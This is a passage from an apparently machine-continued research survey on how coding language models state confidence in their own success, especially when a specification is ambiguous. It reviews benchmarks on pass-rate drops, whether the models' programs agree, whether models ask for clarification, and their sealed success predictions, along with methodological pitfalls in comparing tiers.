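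They applied these methods to three pairs of smaller and larger models on five sets of questions, none about writing code. The adjustment reversed the original ranking in 0% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the method and score. The highest rate, which would be 8 of 15 comparisons, came from reweighting ECE with stated confidence.

Reversals that common show that the original rankings are fragile, but not that the adjusted rankings are right, because matching on outcomes can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a strong model that states 90% on every task and passes 90% of them still states 90% after its results are reweighted to a 60% pass rate, so it appears 30 points overconfident. Keeping only the tasks that both models pass or both fail causes a similar problem. Suppose a weak model states 60% on every task and passes 60 of 100, the strong model passes those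 same 60, and both fail another 10. The weak model's pass rate on those 70 tasks is 86%, so it appears 26 points underconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated on all 100.

It is safer to choose tasks using the results of separate pilot attempts and then score new attempts. A model that stated the exact chance of success for every task would stay calibrated under this kind of selection, but not if researchers selected tasks using the outcomes being scored. However, the stronger tier gets harder tasks than the weaker one, so the two no longer face the same specifications.

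Giving every tier the same tasks and keeping all the results avoids that problem, provided the tasks suit all the tiers. If the weakest model fails nearly everything, its few passes provide little evidence about discrimination. Ghosh and colleagues recorded whether pilot accuracy fell between 25% and 80% for each model and question set. A coding study could use a similar range to pick tasks that every tier sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

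Researchers can then report each model's skill relative to a constant forecast of its own pass rate. This test is demanding even for recent models. On a benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, five of fifteen models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the models, 0.103, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. A human tester who answered only 70.5% correctly scored 0.105.

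Skill still depends partly on the pass rate. In the earlier example where both models state 90% on everything, the strong model has a skill of 0 and the weak one a skill of about −0.38. Both would have an AUROC of 0.5, because neither model's stated confidence distinguishes one task from another. A fair comparison of tiers therefore needs to report the pass rate and either AUROC or resolution alongside skill.

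### How much the wording moves the number

Before comparing stronger and weaker models, researchers also need to know how much a model's stated confidence depends on how they ask for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked again how likely each answer was to be correct. One new prompt rephrased the question, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong.

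The average answer moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points. Four to nine of the 99 answers (4.0% to 9.1%) crossed an 80% threshold, so a company that accepted everything above that level would have treated those answers differently because of the wording. Both new prompts lowered Sonnet's AUROC, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, while the rephrased question raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the AUROC changes are uncertain.

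Calibration also depended on when the researchers asked for the model's confidence. DeepSeek was well calibrated (ECE 0.029) when it gave its confidence along with the answer. When they asked about the same answers in a separate turn, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right.

Ghosh and colleagues found much less agreement between question formats. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. About 87% of the numerical answers were 90 or higher, which limited how strongly they could correlate with the other formats.

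The models could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet they passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. These small models had at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

The wording of the question can even change whether the stronger or the weaker model looks better calibrated. An unrelated paper, also titled *Beyond Confidence* (2026), compared success estimates based on questions about effort, ability and confidence. With the confidence question, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was overconfident by 41 points and a 30-billion-parameter one by 17. With the effort question, the smaller model looked better calibrated because its estimates were 5 points too high, while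 the larger model's were 19 points too low.

The scale used to report confidence also affects the results. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence clusters on a few values. At the value it stated most often, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 6, 10 and 14 points on three sets of questions. Clustering also produces many ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5.

Grading errors can look like poor calibration too. Meyer and colleagues first used an automatic grader that marked several correct trivia answers as wrong. After they corrected these grades and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%.

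### A design for open interface details

To test whether each model tier lowers its confidence enough when a specification is ambiguous, researchers can write two versions of the specification for every task. One version settles each detail the way the hidden tests require, and the other leaves some details open. The tests stay the same, so apart from chance, any fall in the pass rate comes from the missing information. Several tiers of one model family attempt both versions with the same reasoning settings, in separate conversations so that a model can't use details from the complete version when it attempts the open one.

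Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The complete version is longer than the open one, and a model might become more confident just because it has more text, so a third version could pad the open one to the same length with irrelevant text. The study should also include complete specifications that are hard for algorithmic reasons, with pass rates close to those of the open ones. If a model's overconfidence grows equally on the hard and open specifications, the hard-easy effect is enough to explain it. If it grows more on the open ones, the model is probably missing the ambiguity.

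The question has to define success. The prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* also rules out tools, self-correction and collaboration. A coding study could ask for the probability that one attempt passes all the hidden tests, and add that the tests may check choices the request does not mention. That warning could lower confidence, so it has to appear with every version. The mathematics prompt gives the model each problem's difficulty rating, which a coding study should leave out because a model could base its forecast on the rating without judging its own ability. Using the same two or three wordings for every tier, chosen in advance, would show whether the result depends on the phrasing.

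A single set of hidden tests represents one author's choices. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) addresses a similar problem in classification, where annotators disagree about the right label. It draws 100 labels per example from the annotators' distribution and averages the calibration error over the draws, so it doesn't treat the majority label as the only correct one. For the orders function, researchers could ask several programmers to settle the open details independently, write tests for each answer, and average the results. A model that stated 80% because four out of five programmers want the newest orders first would then get credit for that estimate.

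Calibration scores for complete and open specifications should be kept separate. Suppose a model states 60% confidence on every task, and passes 90% of the complete tasks and 30% of an equal number of open ones. Its combined ECE is zero, although its confidence is off by 30 percentage points in each condition. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) found a milder case in real data, where the ECE for all recordings combined was lower than the average ECE for the separate datasets.

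Combining conditions can also inflate AUROC. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a baseline that used only the number of steps an agent had taken could match or beat a real confidence signal when the researchers pooled all the steps, because successful and failed attempts differ in length. At the first step, where the step count is the same for every attempt, the baseline scored exactly 0.5.

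Repeated attempts estimate a model's chance of success on each task, but they help less when a specification is ambiguous, because the model may interpret it the same way every time. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole tasks. This means drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all of each task's attempts, versions and tiers together, recalculating the result, and repeating the process a few thousand times.

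The main result should be the interaction between tier and ambiguity, which is the difference between the tiers in how much the overconfidence gap grows:

interaction = (open gap − complete gap) for the weak tier − (open gap − complete gap) for the strong tier

A positive value means that overconfidence grew more in the weak tier. In the invented results below, the pass rates are those from the orders example:

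| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification: stated, passed | 95%, 95% | 90%, 60% |
| Open specification: stated, passed | 60%, 32% | 70%, 20% |
| Overconfidence gap, complete then open | 0, then 28 points | 30, then 50 points |
| Growth in the gap | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fall in confidence as a share of the fall in pass rate | 56% | 50% |

The weak model is more overconfident on both clear and ambiguous specifications, but ambiguity increased the strong model's overconfidence by 8 points more, giving an interaction of −8 points. However, the strong model lowered its confidence by a slightly larger share of the fall in its pass rate. The two measures disagree because the strong model's pass rate started higher and fell further. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the data and report both.

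Such a study needs many tasks. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, gave each model three attempts at 60 tasks. Two leading models differed by 6.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The margin of error was 10.3 points on the optimistic assumption that every task is equally difficult, and would be about 18 points if each model either passed or failed all three attempts at a task.

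An interaction combines four pass rates, while a simple difference uses two, so the interaction's margin of error would be about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 15 to 25 points with 60 tasks. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 130 to 380 tasks. This calculation leaves out variation in stated confidence and treats the four pass rates as independent. The real margin could be narrower because every tier attempts both versions of the same tasks.

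## Experiments on ambiguous specifications: failures, agreement and clarification

Several groups have run part of the paired comparison of clear and ambiguous specifications described above. Most didn't ask models to state their confidence, but their results show how far a calibrated model's confidence should fall when a specification is ambiguous. They also show whether models signal gaps in a request in other ways, such as writing different programs on different attempts or asking a question.

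### How far pass rates fall

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* covers the three rewritten versions of 378 short Python tasks (MBPP+) described earlier, as well as underspecified versions of 164 Python functions (HumanEval+) and 182 competition problems (LiveCodeBench). The table shows pass rates for one attempt per task. The "share kept" is the pass rate on the open version divided by the pass rate on the clear one.

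| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5: clear, open | Share kept | GPT-4.1-mini: clear, open | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous wording | 79.7%, 44.0% | 55% | 75.8%, 36.4% | 48% |
| MBPP+, missing requirement | 79.7%, 39.1% | 49% | 75.8%, 32.7% | 43% |
| MBPP+, conflicting requirements | 79.7%, 12.9% | 16% | 75.8%, 11.2% | 15% |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 92.9%, 87.9% | 95% | 84.1%, 71.4% | 85% |
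| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 30.8%, 28.5% | 93% | 28.1%, 25.2% | 90% |

If a model implements both versions equally well, the share kept estimates the match probability. Sonnet kept the larger share in every row, which fits the idea that stronger models guess authors' choices better. But the two models come from different developers, and either may have memorized the original wording of these public tasks. The paper also tested Qwen3-32B, but its pass rates on the tasks with a missing requirement are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits Qwen.

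A calibrated Sonnet should have lowered its confidence by about 36 points on the ambiguously worded MBPP+ tasks and by only 5 on those from HumanEval+. The paper attributes the smaller drops on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench to the input and output examples that remained in those descriptions. For the orders function, one sample result would settle the sort order and the date format, but not how to handle an unknown user.

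Researchers can also remove so much of a specification that a model has little left to guess from. One method in *ClarEval (2026)*, a benchmark built from 750 coding problems, deletes the task's goal and keeps only its context.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, made subtler changes. Their benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 Python tasks. A language model rewrote each task in four ways, using an ambiguous word, ambiguous grammar or an ambiguous phrase, or leaving out a detail. In one task, "remove duplicate occurrences" can mean keeping the first copy of each repeated number or dropping every number that repeats. People checked the rewrites for 328 tasks. The six models tested are now old, dating from March 2023 (GPT-4) to January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1). On average, ambiguity lowered their pass rate by 7.2 points.

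The paper reports that ambiguity hurt highly advanced models most, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on BigCodeBench tasks under each of the four kinds of ambiguity. No other model lost more than about 10 points on those tasks. Such a uniform loss in one model could have another cause, such as a formatting problem. On the HumanEval+ tasks, the losses show no clear order by tier. GPT-4 lost about 8 points on average. CodeLlama, the weakest model, lost only 4 points, but that was 12% of its original pass rate, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points, or 4%. Claude 3.5 lost 13 points, mostly because of a 31-point fall on ambiguous grammar.

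### Why agreement is a weak warning sign

If ambiguity made a model write different programs on different attempts, a developer could detect gaps by running the model several times and comparing the results. Orchid offers some support for this. The researchers ran each model five times per requirement and counted how many pairs of programs had different results on at least one test. These are the rates on the HumanEval+ tasks:

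| Model | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 23.96% | 38.61% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.67% | 22.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83% | 17.45% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.83% | 21.16% |
| GPT-4 | 14.09% | 28.29% |
| Across models | 30.60% | 36.45% |

Disagreement roughly doubled for GPT-4 and more than doubled for DeepSeek-V3. But even with an ambiguous requirement, 72% of GPT-4's pairs had the same test results. Each model's test results also varied on clear requirements, presumably because some attempts had bugs.

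In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, researchers sampled ten programs per task and compared their behaviour on the benchmark's test inputs. Sonnet 4.5's programs became more inconsistent on average on underspecified tasks, but all ten behaved identically on 60% of the ambiguously worded MBPP+ tasks and 66% of those with a missing requirement. The paper calls this semantic collapse, which it considers detrimental if the shared behaviour is wrong. Detrimental collapse affected between 23% and 55% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewrite, compared with roughly one in ten of the originals.

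For GPT-4.1-mini, the published figures make it possible to estimate how often unanimous programs were wrong:

| Task version | All ten programs agreed | All ten agreed and were wrong | Share of unanimous tasks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous wording | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP+, missing requirement | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP+, conflicting requirements | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
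| HumanEval+, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

A developer who trusted GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguously worded tasks whenever ten of its programs agreed would accept a wrong program nearly half the time. On LiveCodeBench, removing information left the rate of detrimental collapse about the same, so the shared errors there probably come from the difficulty of the problems rather than from ambiguity.

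Agreement fails as a warning because repeated sampling measures how much the model's own choices vary. That can be very different from how much authors' choices vary, which is what the risk of a mismatch depends on.

Drawing more samples only partly helps. If a model would produce some other behaviour in a fraction ε of its attempts, the chance that k attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. Ten identical programs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that would appear in more than about 26% of attempts. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 attempts per task, which would cost over $391 for Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP+ tasks, according to the paper. Even then, the developer would know only that the model nearly always makes the same choice.

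This problem may be worse in stronger models, because a model with stronger defaults gives more consistent answers. Sonnet 4.5's answers were unanimous more often than GPT-4.1-mini's on four of the five sets of underspecified tasks. This is only weak evidence, because it compares just two models, from different developers.

Methods that use disagreement to decide when to ask a question have the same weakness. The researchers simulated a dialogue in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question only when its programs disagreed, and another model answered as the user. On the ambiguously worded tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% on the clear versions. On 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, the questions didn't always help, because they concerned differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ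 only on empty input, the model asks only about empty input and misses the mistake they share.

Using several different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a small exercise with six agents (two Haiku, two Sonnet, one Opus and one GPT-5.5). Each built a token-bucket rate limiter, which gives every client a balance of tokens that refills over time and denies requests whose cost exceeds that balance. The description gave the input and output types but didn't say how to handle a cost that was zero, negative or above the bucket's capacity. Each program then ran the same sequence of 22 events.

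| Input | What the six programs did | What the slides required |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0 | All six allowed it | Reject it |
| Cost of −1 | Five allowed it, and four raised the balance above capacity | Reject it |
| Cost of 10, capacity of 5 | Five gave a time to try again | Deny it and say that it can never succeed |

The third case could leave a scheduler endlessly retrying a request that will never fit. On the zero-cost request, every tier made the same choice, which was wrong under the required rules. The slides don't identify the model behind each program, so readers can't tell which model handled the other two cases differently. The exercise shows that models of different tiers can share a default, but because the slides don't include stated confidence, it can't show whether Haiku was surer of that default than Opus.

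### Two agents and one class

Agents that work separately also have to match each other's choices. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write 51 Python classes from specifications at four levels of detail. The most detailed had complete descriptions with examples, and the least detailed had only the methods' names and inputs. In one condition, one agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the methods without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves.

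The single agent passed 88.6% of the tests with the most detailed specification and 55.8% with the least detailed. Removing only the examples lowered its pass rate by 11 percentage points, further evidence that examples settle details the text leaves open. The two agents' pass rate fell from 58.2% with the most detailed specification to 24.6% with the least detailed. Given the instruction to "add to the job_listings list", both agents could store the data in a list. Given only an instruction to publish positions, one might choose a list and the other a dictionary, and their methods would fail when combined even if each half was sound.

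The design makes such clashes more likely than usual. Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to always use lists and the other to always use dictionaries. He also hid the constructor, the code that sets up the class's shared data, from the pair but not from the single agent. When both agents could see it, they still scored 15.7 points below a single agent on average. Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that the instructions don't cause the penalty, but the agents still had opposite instructions in that test.

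To test what would recover the lost performance, Chacón Sartori had a third agent merge two programs written from the barest specification. The merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests when the third agent had the same bare specification and 88.9% when it had the full one. A single agent that had the full specification from the start passed 88.3%. Adding a list of conflicts between the two programs made no difference with the bare specification and lowered the result to 82.3% with the full one. The full specification was therefore enough to recover the lost performance. The experiment doesn't show that the separate programs were of any use, because the merging agent could have rewritten the class from scratch, and with either specification it did about as well as an agent working alone.

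A repeat with Haiku 4.5 gave almost the same single-agent results as Sonnet 4, 86.6% with the fullest specification and 55.2% with the barest. The repeat is weak evidence about differences between model tiers, because the two models were about equally good at the fully specified tasks and Haiku 4.5 is from a later generation.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

Asking a question is a more direct sign that a model has noticed a gap in the specification. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents received either the full issue or the summary and could ask a simulated user questions. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, a firmer one told them to check that they had all the necessary information, and the strongest told them that asking was critical to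 success.

The Claude results can be compared across model tiers. Each cell gives the share of vague summaries on which the agent failed to ask for clarification, followed by the share of full issues on which it asked unnecessarily.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Firmer prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 97%, 0% | 90%, 2% | 66%, 6% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 81%, 0% | 9%, 24% | 10%, 36% |
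| Sonnet 4 | 44%, 8% | 42%, 10% | 18%, 3% |

Haiku rarely asked for clarification, even when told that asking was critical. Sonnet 3.5 asked about most of the vague summaries when urged to ask, but it also asked about many complete issues. Sonnet 4 was the best at distinguishing vague summaries from complete issues. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and left out code and error messages, so they were probably easier to spot than one missing rule in an otherwise complete specification.

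The pattern doesn't hold outside the Claude family. Qwen 3 Coder solves about as many of the full issues as Sonnet 4, but it never asked a question under any of the prompts. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly. When a model doesn't ask, the reason may therefore be how its developer trained it to work rather than a failure to notice the gap.

In a separate experiment, the researchers required the models to ask questions. Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 then recovered a similar share of their performance on the full issues, up to 80%, and Sonnet 4 recovered 89%. Haiku's questions drew out as much new information as Sonnet 3.5's by one measure, so its main weakness seems to have been deciding when to ask. However, some of Haiku's recovery came from learning which files needed editing, which the simulated user could also reveal. Haiku obtained this information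 on 25% of issues, compared with 9% for Sonnet 3.5.

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be good at coding without being good at clarification. They deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems and wrote a question that would recover each piece. At every turn, a model had to either ask one question or submit its code. If its question matched a prepared one, it received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that nothing was ambiguous.

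Their main score rewards asking the prepared questions early. A useful question at turn i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the best possible total for that number of turns. On a problem with two gaps, a model that asks one useless question and then one useful one scores 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39. A model that asks about one of three gaps and then stops scores the full 1, so the score doesn't penalize stopping early.

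| Model | Pass rate, complete | Pass rate, open, with a chance to ask | Questions per task | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 | 0.22 |

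The models rank differently by pass rate on complete problems than by question score. GPT-4o was the weakest at coding but scored higher on its questions than Sonnet 4.5. Turning on reasoning for Sonnet raised its pass rate on complete problems slightly but left its question score at 0.12. Six models from five developers are too few to establish a general rule, but the results show that a model can be good at coding and poor at clarification.

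The score also depends on both the ability to notice a gap and the willingness to ask. Sonnet asked only 0.29 questions per task, so it asked on at most 29% of tasks. If tasks without a question count as zero, its average score on the tasks where it asked was at least 0.41, better than DeepSeek's overall. Sonnet also kept 78% of its pass rate on the open problems, the same share as DeepSeek, which asked five times as often. Sonnet may have guessed well or remembered the original problems, which are public.

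Some of the deletions may not have removed any information the models needed. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a stack of cards always has at least one card, and a model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack. But the remaining text still said that the stack starts with 100 cards. In another, they removed a sample answer showing the shortest palindrome, though the text still asked for a shortest one. A careful programmer could have solved both, so these failures should count as implementation errors, not as wrong guesses about what the author wanted.

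Models did worst when a problem had several gaps. The best model asked the right question on 30% of problems with one gap, but no model asked both questions on more than 8% of problems with two. Models also rarely asked about comparison rules, such as how to order items or break ties. The best model asked about only 12.5% of those gaps, which suggests that models would rarely ask about the sort order in the orders function.

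When asked directly whether a requirement is ambiguous, models make the opposite error and flag clear ones. When Yang and colleagues tested this with Orchid, about half of the requirements the models flagged were clear, which is no better than flagging everything in an even mix of clear and ambiguous requirements. Claude 3.5 often caught more than 96% of the ambiguous requirements, but it also flagged most of the clear ones. Some of the flags on clear requirements may have been right, since the original benchmark tasks have gaps of their own. A model that never raises a gap while coding may report one in almost any request when asked, so a drop in stated confidence after a prompt about ambiguity is informative only if it is larger for ambiguous requests than for clear ones.

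Asking good questions doesn't guarantee good code either. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on six models 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. The agents had to build whole programs from vague product descriptions, and could put questions to a simulated user. Asking questions closed only part of the gap between working from a vague description and working from a complete one. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests, and they often failed to turn the answers into a working program. A model should therefore state higher confidence after asking its questions, but not as high as it would for a complete specification.

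### Writing the details down first

The person making the request can also settle the details before the model starts. Some of the 72 developers in Onagh and Nayebi's study did this. One group could prompt ChatGPT-4o however they liked. Another first filled in a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking.

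Programs written without a template failed an average of 21.54 of the 33 hidden tests, compared with 19.67 for those written with the shorter template and 11.38 with the longer one. The biggest improvement was on tests of rules that must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93% without a template to 31% with the longer one. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant. However, in a model that adjusted for the task, the advantage of the longer template was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205), so its size is uncertain.

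The confidence estimates in this study come from the developers. Those without a template were overconfident by about 23 points, the figure mentioned earlier. Those with the shorter template were overconfident by about 6 points, and those with the longer one were underconfident by about 22. ChatGPT-4o gave no estimates of its own, so the study can't show whether a template would also make a model more cautious.

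## Predictions of success made before scoring

Few of the experiments on ambiguous specifications recorded how likely models thought they were to succeed. Other studies required each model to predict how likely it was to succeed before it saw any result. These studies are the main evidence on whether the weakest models are the most overconfident, but most of their tasks were well specified, so they can't show whether a model notices a missing detail. In two comparisons from 2026, the weakest model was the most overconfident by a wide margin. Studies of more models found no such pattern across model families.

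### Terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared three models on terminal tasks, which a model completes by typing commands into a command line. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion and can run on a consumer device. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The tasks came from two benchmarks, OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

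Before each model attempted a task, the researchers gave it only the task's text, without access to the files it would be working on, and asked for the probability that it would succeed, as a single number between 0 and 1. They asked five times and averaged the answers. They then ran 32 attempts at each task and compared the success rate with the prediction.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
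| TBLite: predicted, passed | 86%, 73% | 77%, 55% | 80%, 42% |
| TBLite: overconfidence gap | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted, passed | 77%, 62% | 56%, 32% | 63%, 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence gap | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

The mean predictions here are the pass rates plus the reported gaps.

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking. The gap between predicted and actual success differs between the two 9-billion-parameter models by 16 points on one benchmark and 17 on the other. Tmax-9B's gap is closer to that of GLM-5.2, a model about 80 times larger, than to that of Qwen3.5-9B, the model it came from. Tmax-9B has a smaller gap than Qwen3.5-9B mostly because it passes more tasks. On TBLite, its pass rate was 13 points higher and its predicted success rate was 3 points lower.

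The predictions were uneven, as two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 show. On `mlflow-register`, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and passed 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and passed 29. On `token-auth-websocket`, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 passed 26 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B passed none.

The Brier scores on TBLite follow the same order, at 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. A constant forecast of each model's own pass rate would score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, so all three models did worse than that. Subtracting each model's average gap from all its predictions would bring the scores to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. GLM-5.2 would then barely beat its constant forecast, and the small models would do no better than theirs. The study therefore provides strong evidence that the small models' predictions were too high, but little evidence that GLM-5.2 is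 better at telling which tasks it will pass.

The pass rates also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the terminal. With a different harness, Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate on TBLite fell from 43% to 25%. The prompt didn't mention the harness, so the model would presumably still have predicted about 80%, a gap of 55 points. On the same assumption, GLM-5.2's gap would range from 2 to 13 points across the four harnesses tested, Tmax-9B's from 19 to 30, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 37 to 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of harness can't explain the ranking. However, the study includes only one large model, from a different developer than the small ones.

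### Sealed predictions for hand-written networks

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) gave models a table of examples, such as concrete mixtures and the strength each one reached. Each model had to write out every number in a small neural network that should predict the answer for rows it hadn't seen. Normally a training program finds these numbers by trial and correction. Here the model couldn't run code or test its network, so it had to work out the pattern from the table and express it as numbers by reasoning alone.

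There were 24 networks per model, one for each combination of 12 datasets and two network designs. For most networks, the model also predicted a range for the score. A script recorded a hash of each file before any scoring, so any later change to a network or prediction could be detected.

For datasets that ask for a category, the score is the share of correct answers. For datasets that ask for a number, a score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means worse. The averages below cover the nine datasets that every model completed, using the better of its two networks for each.

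| Model | Average score | Results inside the predicted range |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0.93 | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.92 | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.79 | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Haiku was the weakest at the task and by far the worst at predicting its scores. It was too optimistic in 17 of its 20 misses, often by a lot. It predicted that one network would score between 0.76 and 0.82, but it scored −0.66.

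Opus's predicted range missed the actual score about half the time, but 6 of its 10 misses were too pessimistic. On one dataset, it found the exact rule and still predicted a score between 0.92 and 0.98, but the network got everything right. In another case it was far too optimistic, predicting 0.85 to 0.93 for a network that scored 0.51.

Sonnet built clearly worse networks than Opus but predicted their scores better. On two of the datasets, its four networks scored between 0.03 and 0.63. Only two of its 18 predictions missed, so at least two of the predictions for those four networks must have allowed for a poor result.

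A model can raise its hit rate by stating wider ranges. The ranges quoted for Haiku are 6 and 13 points wide, and those quoted for Opus run from less than 1 point to 20, but the paper doesn't give an average width for each model. The models also didn't say how likely a result was to fall inside a range, so a hit rate of 47% isn't miscalibration in the strict sense. Narrow ranges don't explain Haiku's largest misses, though, since the score of −0.66 was 1.42 below the bottom of its range.

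The models were not tested under identical conditions. Haiku 4.5 belongs to an older generation than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so the comparison mixes capability tier with release date. Sonnet produced nothing for three datasets, including the concrete mixtures, and these don't count against it. Opus worked in the same session in which the artificial datasets were designed, although a random rotation and rescaling hid their details. Its total excludes five networks for which it predicted only that they would match its simpler design. All five did, and counting them would raise its hit rate to 58%.

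Models far weaker than Haiku finish too little work for anyone to measure how overconfident they are. Garrido Merchán discarded an early trial with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which produced unusable networks and predicted a score of 15 ± 5 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Five other small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, failed to complete the easiest dataset, which requires fitting a straight line to 20 points.

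This task has a different kind of gap from the orders function. The instructions specified the whole interface, including the inputs, the outputs and the shape of the network, but left out the function itself, which the model could see only through the rows of data. A careful reader can recover what the rows show, as with sample results for the orders function, but not a choice about unknown users that appears nowhere. Haiku's result shows that a model can badly misjudge its own work, but not how Haiku would treat an unspecified interface detail.

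### Where the pattern breaks down

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. Each task gives the function's signature, a description of its inputs and outputs, and an example of its use, so it leaves fewer interface details open than the orders request does. The researchers told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

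Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, despite the warning. Overconfidence fell with each step up in capability among the Claude models but showed no trend among the GPT and Llama models, which is the split result mentioned earlier. If low capability were enough to cause overconfidence, all three families should have shown the trend. The Claude models also differ in release date as well as tier, since they range from Haiku 3.5 to later models such as Sonnet 4.5.

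The results for discrimination were similar. Most models ranked tasks better than chance, but AUROC improved with capability only among the Claude models. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to how people use them now.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave every model the same pass rate by selecting tasks instead of using the earlier reweighting. They kept 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and drew from both groups equally often. Two models released later needed a slightly different selection. A model received nine of these tasks in a row as paid contracts. For each one, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one.

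All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% at the ninth contract, even after seeing the results of their earlier attempts. More capable models tended to learn more from these results, but there were exceptions. Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Low pass rates can't explain these differences, because the pass rates were the same.

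The selection limits what this experiment can show about tiers. It removed every task that some models solved and others failed, and those are the tasks where a weak model's calibration matters most. Choosing tasks by their outcomes can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, as explained earlier.

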